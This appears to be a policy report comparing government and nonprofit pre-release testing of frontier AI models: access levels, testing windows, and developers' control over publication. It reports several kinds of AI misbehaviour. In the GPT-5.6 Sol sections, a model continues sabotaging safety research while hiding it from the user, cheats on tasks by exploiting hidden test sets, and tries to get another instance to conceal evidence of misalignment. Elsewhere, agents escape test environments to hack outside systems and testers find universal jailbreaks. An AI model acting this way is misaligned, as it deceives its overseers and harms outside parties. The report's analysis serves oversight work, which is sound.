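In its first year, the UK institute signed a memorandum of understanding with the American one. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

Under the AI Security Institute's plans at that time, even the lightest tests would take one to two weeks, including checking and writing up the results. If the results suggested a jump in a dangerous ability, staff would spend one to two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks. The most serious cases could take several more weeks of expert red-teaming and trials comparing what people can do with and without the model. If these stages ran one after another, testing a worrying model would take more than a month, longer than any of METR's testing windows with OpenAI.

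The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave NIST (the standards agency that houses CAISI) access to each company's major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's policy, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta had not signed one by late June, as Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*.

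By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that are still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part in evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A developer that gives CAISI a model may therefore be giving it to other parts of the government too.

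Much more is public about the UK institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose abilities METR could not measure reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the institute's work on cyberattacks, sabotage, monitoring and safeguards. The model succeeded at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that the model could attack small, poorly defended business networks once inside them, but warned that real networks are larger and more complex than its simulations.

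The institute also looked for sabotage of AI safety research. It found no confirmed case when it assigned the model research tasks. When it placed the model in work where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of attempts. In 76% of those cases, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not tell the user. The institute could see this because it had the model's full chain of thought, which it had lacked for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

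For the safeguard tests, OpenAI gave the institute what it calls extensive grey-box access. Testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that screens conversations and the exact policy it applies. They also saw immediately how safety classifiers had labelled each attempt. In every round they found universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat the safeguards across many requests. They often needed only hours to develop them. OpenAI worked to fix the ones they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find more. OpenAI's account of all this work omits when the institute's access began and how long it lasted.

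CAISI tested the same model. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, but it does not report the test results. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the nonprofit SecureBio tested a version without guardrails, which achieved the highest scores it had yet recorded on several expert-level biology tests.

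| Tester of GPT-5.6 Sol | Subject | Access described | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks, sabotage, monitoring, safeguards | Full chain of thought; inside view of safeguards | OpenAI's summary |
| CAISI | No details from Axios | No details from Axios | A press report that it had tested the model |
| METR | Long tasks done alone | Final checkpoint, raw chain of thought, "railfree" version | METR's own report; OpenAI's summary |
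| SecureBio | Biology | Version without guardrails | Test scores |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, deception, sabotage | Not stated by OpenAI | OpenAI's summary |
| Irregular, a security company | Cyberattacks | Not stated by OpenAI | OpenAI's summary |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | Jailbreaks | More than a month; inside view of safeguards | OpenAI's summary |

Testers outside government also had deep access. The private red-teamers could read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifier labels, and METR and SecureBio both had a version of the model without its safeguards.

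### The case for a government institute

Governments hold secret information about attackers, and the UK institute regards this as a particular advantage of state evaluators. A tester who knows which steps a hostile group finds difficult can check whether a model helps with those steps. The argument is plausible but hard to check from outside, because the tests that would prove it are secret. Private testers can also learn a lot without such knowledge. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on current commercial software and hardware, and the model found previously unknown flaws, including one that let a malicious app read other apps' private data on a common mobile operating system.

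Secure facilities are a more practical advantage. The Commons committee notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments, and the UK institute had a minor incident of its own when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service, which set off a security alert in the institute's systems. A well-equipped nonprofit could monitor its tests as closely, though it could not hold classified material so easily. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

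Public money frees an institute from relying on developers for its income, though a nonprofit can also refuse developers' payments, as METR does. The UK institute receives £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Some of this money benefits other evaluators, because the institute built Inspect, free software for running tests that several national institutes and independent evaluators now use.

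The UK institute has no power to restrict or halt a release, which the Commons committee lists among the gaps in British law. In Britain, this weakens the strongest argument for giving governments access, which is that they can act on what they find. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July 2026 even though the institute expected more jailbreaks to be found. It was up to OpenAI, not the institute, to decide whether the reasons for going ahead were good enough. The company had several layers of safeguards, continued testing after release, and believed that broad access would help defenders fix weaknesses before attackers improved.

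The US government can restrict access to a model, and it has not always needed its own testers to do so. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order reportedly came after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak of Mythos 5, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company. A nonprofit could have given the same warning. The government's power to act is therefore a good reason to make sure it receives findings, but a weaker reason to make it the only tester.

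### The case for a nonprofit

Nonprofits find it easier to publish than the government institutes do. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described independent confirmation of the model's abilities as scarce and cited only METR and SecureBio as sources. OpenAI wrote the system card's account of the UK institute's findings.

This contrast has exceptions. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and both government institutes put their names to a public report on o1 in 2024. A government institute can therefore report publicly if its government wants it to. But ministers and officials can change their minds between one model and the next, and a developer's promise to give an institute access doesn't prevent this.

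In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The two governments had been testing models together less than two years earlier. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), citing press reports, says that the institute regained access after 17 days. That is longer than most of METR's testing windows with OpenAI, so an interruption of that length could make an institute miss an entire pre-deployment test.

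A government can still cut off a nonprofit's access to models, although the nonprofit has no foreign policy of its own. The June export controls applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so an evaluator with foreign staff would presumably have had to exclude them or lose access. American politics also affects what official testers look for. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes keeping models aligned with human values, towards protection against threats such as cyberattacks. Nonprofits can continue to study a danger after it is no longer a government priority.

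The two kinds of tester differ less clearly in their specialist expertise. Apollo Research has concentrated on scheming, and its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol went into detail that a general assessment might miss. In 16% of samples, the model's output mentioned a suspicion that it was in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower rate might mean the model was less aware of being tested, or only that its awareness was harder to see. But the UK institute studied closely related questions about sabotage and hidden reasoning, so a government body can build the same expertise.

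Having more than one tester may matter more than what kind of testers they are. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol unusually prone to cheating. In the UK institute's cyber tests, the model attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less often than GPT-5.5, which did so in 15%. The two testers used different tasks, so both results may be right. But someone who saw only the institute's figures could have concluded that cheating was becoming less of a problem.

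### Executive Order 14409

American policy has since given intelligence and security agencies a larger role in testing. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which requires agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

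Thirty days would be generous by the standards of METR's work with OpenAI, but the order makes it a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply. The period also ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model could complete the process without anyone testing whether it helps to make biological weapons or evades human control.

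The administration completed the detailed framework in early August but planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Sources briefed on the framework told Axios that it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk. Few government employees would have access, and they would work in high-security environments with detailed logs. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the release versions, which would reduce the problem METR had with early checkpoints of o3.

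These are sensible protections for a model that might be dangerous. But outsiders cannot check whether officials follow them, because the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no technically qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes involving federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. Involving them would take more time and money but would provide a second opinion on secret tests. The public would probably learn little more, since the centres' work would be classified.

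### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

The administration intervened in a release before the framework was ready. On 25 June a source told Axios that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, citing security. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had already shown officials its plans and the model's abilities.

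OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 organisations the next day. It proposed names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). After more meetings and CAISI's tests, OpenAI announced a wide release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI also described its decision as voluntary, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the wider pattern an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. OpenAI had good reason to comply whatever the request's legal status, since Anthropic had lost the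 use of its two newest models to government controls two weeks earlier. The Commerce Department lifted those controls only on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced.

There was a reasonable case for the delay. OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the wide release, and the UK institute's jailbreaks suggest that the safeguards needed it. Two weeks is a short time to wait if a model might help criminals break into networks. But outsiders could not judge whether the restriction was necessary. OpenAI placed the model below its own threshold for critical cyber danger, and the White House cited no test result to the contrary in its statement to Axios.

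Early access can give a government knowledge of a model and an opportunity to hold it back. This is desirable if the model is dangerous, but it may also make developers less willing to share. A nonprofit is less able to delay a launch, so a developer may be more candid with it, but also freer to ignore its findings. A demand for government testing should therefore set terms for delays. It could require officials who ask for a delay to give the reason and an end date in writing, and require the developer to announce the request. OpenAI announced the request for GPT-5.6, so the announcement requirement is feasible.

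### Whether access is still voluntary

In the United States, testing before release remains voluntary in law. The executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This leaves the government's other powers untouched, and the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The White House Accord added more voluntary commitments in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). A leading American developer can legally refuse to share a model, but it now has to consider what the government might do in response.

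Developers also give Britain access voluntarily, and the government wants to keep it that way for now. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for independent researchers to receive advanced models before commercial release, and for independent evaluation to become an established requirement. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law requiring such tests. He argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that if Britain acted alone it could lose access to technology it needs, including for its own security. The government hopes to agree international safeguards during its G20 presidency in 2027, as Business Quarter reports.

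Reynolds has a point, since a foreign company could respond to a British law by keeping its model out of Britain. But the voluntary arrangement also leaves Britain dependent on decisions made in Washington, as the events of September showed. A law would help only if developers valued the British market enough to comply and their own government let them.

### Naming both kinds of recipient

A demand for access could cover both a government institute and at least one nonprofit. The institute could test for dangers that require classified knowledge and pass urgent findings to people with power to act. The nonprofit could examine subjects the government neglects and publish the results. Serving two testers would take more of the developer's staff time, so the requirement would make most sense for its most capable new models.

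Naming both a government institute and a nonprofit as recipients does not guarantee that either can report its findings. Executive Order 14409 provides for nondisclosure requirements on the government's side, and a nonprofit's contract may give the developer control over publication. The nonprofit therefore needs its own agreement with the developer, including a right to publish. It should also be able to work without receiving classified information, because secrecy rules could otherwise prevent it from reporting even what it discovered independently. Both should start testing at the same time, so that a dispute between governments cannot delay the nonprofit.

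The institute may have to keep some results secret, but it could still confirm the basic facts of each test. CAISI's announcement of more than 40 evaluations gave only the total, so readers could not tell from it whether a particular model had been evaluated.

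## The EU Code of Practice: a written standard for depth and time

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains a written minimum testing time for outside evaluators, 20 business days. No published British or American arrangement has one. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones on the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text.

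### When signatories must use outside evaluators

Signatories agree to assess a model's risks in full before placing it on the market. They must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each danger, the company must use independent evaluators as well as its own testers. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially or answer to its management. They need expertise in the subject and adequate security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

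One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This is a sensible way to save evaluators' scarce time on small updates. But the company makes these judgements itself, and it may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk. An exempted model can apparently serve as the reference for the next one, so a company might make a series of small updates that add up to a larger change without any outside test.

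The other exemption is for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators are scarce, so a company may fail to find one despite an honest search. It could also fail because it offered terms that no careful evaluator would accept, so a demand modelled on the Code should require the company to publish the terms it offered.

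### What evaluators should receive

Like the Seoul commitments, the chapter relies heavily on the word "appropriate", but it defines the term. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The chapter gives examples of access: activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token), the chain of thought, and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also receive relevant information, such as earlier test results and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The company has to provide enough computing power for repeat runs and engineering help to fix faults that might lower scores. It may not store or analyse an evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission.

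Under the chapter, evaluators should have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period that "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The figure is therefore a benchmark rather than a fixed minimum, although Charnock and colleagues at one point call it a requirement. A signatory that allowed ten days would not automatically break its commitment, but it would need to explain why ten were enough. The chapter also does not specify when the period starts or whether the evaluator must have the final checkpoint by then.

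Companies report all this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Their report must describe the access and resources they gave outside evaluators, or the evaluators can send those details directly. A company that used no outside evaluators must justify the exemption. The full report is due by the day the model goes on the market, though the AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

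The public is entitled to much less information than officials are. Companies have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it need not include the length of testing. Officials could compare every testing window with the 20-day benchmark, but campaigners would depend on what companies and evaluators chose to disclose.

The Code protects publication most clearly after a model is released. Signatories must then give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its least restricted version, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and may delay publication by no more than 30 business days unless the circumstances are exceptional. The chapter does not limit publication delays for tests done before release.

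### Who has signed, and how far enforcement has gone

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers outside testing. When the first 26 companies joined, Kroet (2025) reported that Meta had refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance by other means.

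The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Article 92 of the Act provides the power to evaluate and lets officials demand access to a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Neither the UK institute nor CAISI has an equivalent power.

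The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, including model evaluation. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

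According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in November for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and how their safety practices had changed. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Their letter suggests that enforcement had not gone beyond questions. The signatories also objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The Commission has not publicly ruled on whether a six-day window is a breach.

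### Three aspects of access and three levels

Charnock and colleagues separate access into three aspects: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They do so because a company could give evaluators four weeks with a model but let them see only its answers, or give them full use of its internals but only for a weekend.

They divide the information into four kinds. Details of the training data suggest which dangerous subjects the model may have learned. The deployment settings include the system prompt, which may show that a model failed to answer because of an instruction rather than a lack of ability. The company's own test methods and results help evaluators find gaps in the company's tests and their own. Descriptions of the safeguards show evaluators where to look for weaknesses.

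More of one aspect of access can sometimes make up for less of another. Token probabilities, for example, save time because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But a backdoor, a behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for someone who has the whole training dataset. A thousand pages of documentation also have little value if the evaluator has only a week to read them and test the model.

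The three access levels (AL1 to AL3) combine these aspects. The last row of the table is an inference from what each level leaves out.

| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Outputs, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, sampling controls, filter responses | AL2 plus activations, gradients, custom training objectives, direct use of filters |
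| Information | Subjects in the training data, system prompt, list and performance of safeguards, company's statements about its own tests | AL1 plus tool and sampling settings, detailed test methods | AL2 plus breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the results |
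| Evaluator can | Find obvious weaknesses; compare the model with and without refusals | Draw out hidden abilities by fine-tuning; estimate rare behaviour more precisely; aim attacks at the safeguards | Look inside the model for signs of deception or sandbagging; check the company's claims against its records |
| Evaluator cannot | Fine-tune the model or measure rare outputs efficiently | Use gradients to search for attacks, or fully inspect internal activity | Prove that no dangerous ability remains |

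Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice under the Code, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. In January 2026, they considered AL2 clearly within developers' reach. At that time, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and none that had received more than 20 business days for testing.

Their description of AL1 is inconsistent about time. AL1 includes at least 20 business days, which they say is enough to rerun tests or design new ones, yet they also describe AL1's time as too short for either. AL1's real constraints are shallow access and limited information.

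AL1 also looks too low as the minimum for a major new model. Although the Code defines best practice as what developers accept, so their habits could keep the standard low, one of its opening principles is that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The chapter also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, including from outside evaluators, and lists fine-tuning among the ways to achieve it. An evaluator who cannot fine-tune the model will struggle to meet that standard. The text therefore provides a good argument for AL2 as the normal level for a significantly more capable model, though the Commission has not endorsed it.

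A demand should still list the items required and not simply ask for "AL2". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three labels but assigns some items to different levels. Charnock and colleagues place the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL1, but Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert place both in AL2, so a developer using their definitions could provide AL1 and withhold the model's reasoning.

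### An illustration: 20 business days cut to six

The timetable below is an invented example in which four evaluators test whether a new model can break into a company's network on its own. They have AL2 access and receive an early checkpoint on day 1 and the final one on day 14. The right-hand columns show the same job done in six business days, with the final checkpoint available from the start.

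| Stage | Days out of 20 | Days out of six | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to the model, check the tools, read the documents | 1–2 | 1 | Most of the reading |
| Run existing tests and study the failures | 3–5 | 2–3 | Diagnosis of less obvious faults |
| Repair tasks, adapt the harness, write new tasks | 6–9 | None | Tests for abilities that the existing tasks miss |
| Fine-tune the model and try other elicitation methods | 10–13 | None | A serious attempt to find the upper limit of its ability |
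| Test the final checkpoint repeatedly | 14–16 | 4 | Two-thirds of the attempts |
| Read transcripts for cheating and sandbagging | 17–18 | 5 | Half the reading time and most repeat tests |
| Question the developer and write the report | 19–20 | 6 | Time to follow up the answers |

With fewer attempts, evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Suppose the model succeeds at the most dangerous attack 5% of the time and the evaluators can make 20 attempts a day. In three days they can make 60 attempts, which gives them a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. In one day they can make only 20, and the chance falls to 64%. They would then miss the ability more than a third of the time, although a real attacker could keep trying.

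A late fault would also do more damage on the shorter timetable. If the developer reported a bug just after the final runs, evaluators on the longer timetable would have four days left, enough to rerun the tests, look quickly at the transcripts and write a report. On the shorter one they would have two days, enough to rerun the tests and write up the scores but not to check whether the model had cheated.

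Doubling the staff would not solve this, because some stages depend on earlier ones. For example, evaluators can't repair a task until they have seen it fail. But an evaluator with proven tools and a model much like its predecessor may not need all 20 days, and the Code allows for this by tying the time to the risk and the novelty of the method. The six-day version is a reasonable check on a minor update but a poor one for a new kind of model such as o1-preview, which METR had about six days to test.

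### Theft, and METR's two security incidents

Developers worry that evaluators, or people who hack them, will steal their secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Hurel and colleagues, whose paper for the British defence think tank RUSI had Google's support, identify seven kinds of security risk, including stolen credentials and access that continues after a test ends. They conclude that each deeper level of access allows more rigorous evaluation but increases the security risk.

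METR's experience in 2026 shows that the worry is reasonable. In February, METR (2026) described elaborate precautions for unreleased models. Staff used an animal codename for each one, even among colleagues who knew which company had made it, and only those working on an evaluation could see that model's outputs. An outside body had certified METR's security controls.

In March, attackers gained access through a researcher's personal server. The researcher had used AI to write an app for running agents, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check. METR (2026) reported in August that an attacker asked an agent on the server for its API key, the credential that lets software use a model. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 in credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations also use models heavily.

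In May, hackers mounted a sustained attack on METR. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. During the attack, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible, including some sensitive model outputs that should not have been in the database. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or taken private data.

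A developer could fairly conclude that evaluators are attractive targets and that a certificate does not prevent careless mistakes. If the stolen key had given access to a helpful-only model, criminals could have spent three weeks using a model that does not refuse requests. A long testing window also keeps such keys active for longer.

The incidents also support the other side. The researcher had no access to sensitive models, so the stolen key worked only for models that were already public. METR believes that nobody took sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and added spending alerts where it can. Most of the failures have ordinary remedies, some of which the developer can provide. At the time of the theft, METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. A developer could issue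 keys with spending limits, restrict them to approved machines and make them expire on the last day of testing.

For the deepest access, the evaluator could work at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues suggest document rooms, escorts and records of every file a visitor opens, all of which other industries use. Casper and colleagues proposed controlled interfaces, which can keep the weights on the company's servers. These would not have prevented the theft of METR's key, because the key was for that kind of interface. On-site work avoids that problem, but it requires travel and supervision and makes the evaluator more dependent on the company's equipment.

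Testing can also put third parties at risk. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that a few of the company's test environments had unintended internet access and that some models then took offensive action against real systems. This justifies strict isolation, but it is a weak reason to keep testing in-house. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

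### Staff time, delay and changing models

The developer's staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and fix faults, and the people who know the model best are usually busy preparing its release. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms, to shorten negotiations, and a single member of staff to coordinate the work. Standard terms would save effort each time, but a coordinator would mostly shift the work to one person, and engineers would still have to investigate faults in the model. The burden is real, but the exemption for similarly safe models is a better way to reduce it than shortening the test of an important model.

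A 20-day test could also delay a launch by four weeks, but only if the company started it after everything else was finished. The Code's benchmark also applies to a signatory's own evaluation teams, so they should already have about 20 business days for most tests. If outside testers work at the same time, the added delay may be small, though it would be larger for a company that currently rushes its internal testing.

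The model may also change during those four weeks, and Charnock and colleagues concede that the evaluator could end up testing something too different from the released version. Developers can reduce this problem by supplying checkpoints in stages. In the invented timetable, the evaluators spend 13 days preparing on an early version and seven on the final one. A demand could likewise require 20 business days overall and guarantee a shorter period with the final checkpoint. A late change or bug would then restart only the shorter period, not the whole four weeks.

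## METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: the right to publish and statements of access

A developer could give an evaluator 20 business days and full access to a model's internals and still control what the public learns from the test. Whether the developer has that control depends on their contract, which outsiders can rarely see. METR described its publication terms in its reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026).

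### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same terms as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential material and intellectual property, and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change the report's conclusions or tone because of the review.

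OpenAI's legal power over publication went further than the informal understanding. METR told readers that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR was free to publish the parts that depended only on information that had since become public.

An informal understanding of this kind works while both sides want it to. A company that received a damaging result a few days before a launch would have a strong reason to rely on the contract instead. The evaluator could do little except complain, and might not be able to explain what the complaint was about.

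METR attached a similar note on independence to its GPT-5 report. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the public version left out details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR sent OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

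METR defends the arrangement. It thinks developers should be able to show outsiders technical details without having them passed on, and that developers may reasonably check a report for accidental leaks. It also wants to test methods of outside evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. This defence has some merit, since OpenAI told METR about misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company and might have told it less if METR could have published everything.

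But METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on. Sato made the same point about GPT-5. Someone who learns only that METR tested a model before release will probably never see that warning.

### What METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and updated answers to METR's questionnaire about risk.

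The model cheated often on METR's tasks. In one case, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test set. METR's estimate of the model's ability therefore depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
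| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The figures differ so much because the model cheated on several of the long tasks. METR's fitted curve crosses 50% early if those attempts count as failures, but beyond the longest tasks, where METR has no data, if they count as successes. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so very different curves fitted the remaining data. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

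All three methods are defensible to a degree. The standard method is supported by the fact that a model that cheats has not shown the skill the task was meant to test. But the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible, so 11.3 hours could be too low. METR adds that the instructions and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

If OpenAI had blocked the report, it could have published the 11.3-hour figure alone and truthfully described it as the result of METR's usual method. Readers would have seen a roughly fourfold increase over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had scored 2 hours 42 minutes seven months earlier. Counting the cheating as success makes the increase about a hundredfold. Both comparisons are rough because METR had updated its task suite. Readers most needed to know that METR trusted neither figure, and a company has little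 reason to publicise that.

Outsiders could not have filled the gap quickly, because the model was still in restricted preview when METR published on 26 June. After the wide release in July, METR could have rerun many of the tasks on the public version and published what it liked.

METR could not have reconstructed its broader conclusions in that way. It based its judgment that the model would not fully automate AI research partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had also described incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this disclosure somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices and reports fairly open misbehaviour would probably also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It also credited OpenAI for monitoring its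 internal use and for not training the model against its own chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

METR added that if a later model showed much less misbehavior, it might have become better behaved or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-deployment testing cannot settle which, because the answer requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

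The reassuring half of the argument is weaker than it appears, because a monitor that catches clumsy deception may still miss careful deception, and METR had seen the model reason about its test environment. But the second half gives readers a specific reason to be suspicious if OpenAI announces a sharp fall in bad behaviour. That half rests partly on incidents that only OpenAI could disclose, and the contract let OpenAI block its publication.

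### Four kinds of control over publication

A developer's "review" of a report can mean at least four things, though people often describe it as a single power. Only one of these meanings lets the company suppress a conclusion.

| Control | What the developer can do | When it is reasonable | What the public can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Stop a report or a conclusion | Rarely, if the developer can already redact secrets | Nothing, unless the evaluator may disclose the veto |
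| Redaction of listed categories | Remove details of agreed kinds, such as trade secrets or customers' data | When publication would harm someone or give away a secret | The conclusions, and the fact that something is missing |
| Delay for fixes | Hold back a finding for a set period | When attackers could use an unrepaired flaw | Everything, but later |
| Comment | Point out errors and argue for changes | Almost always | Everything the evaluator decides to keep |

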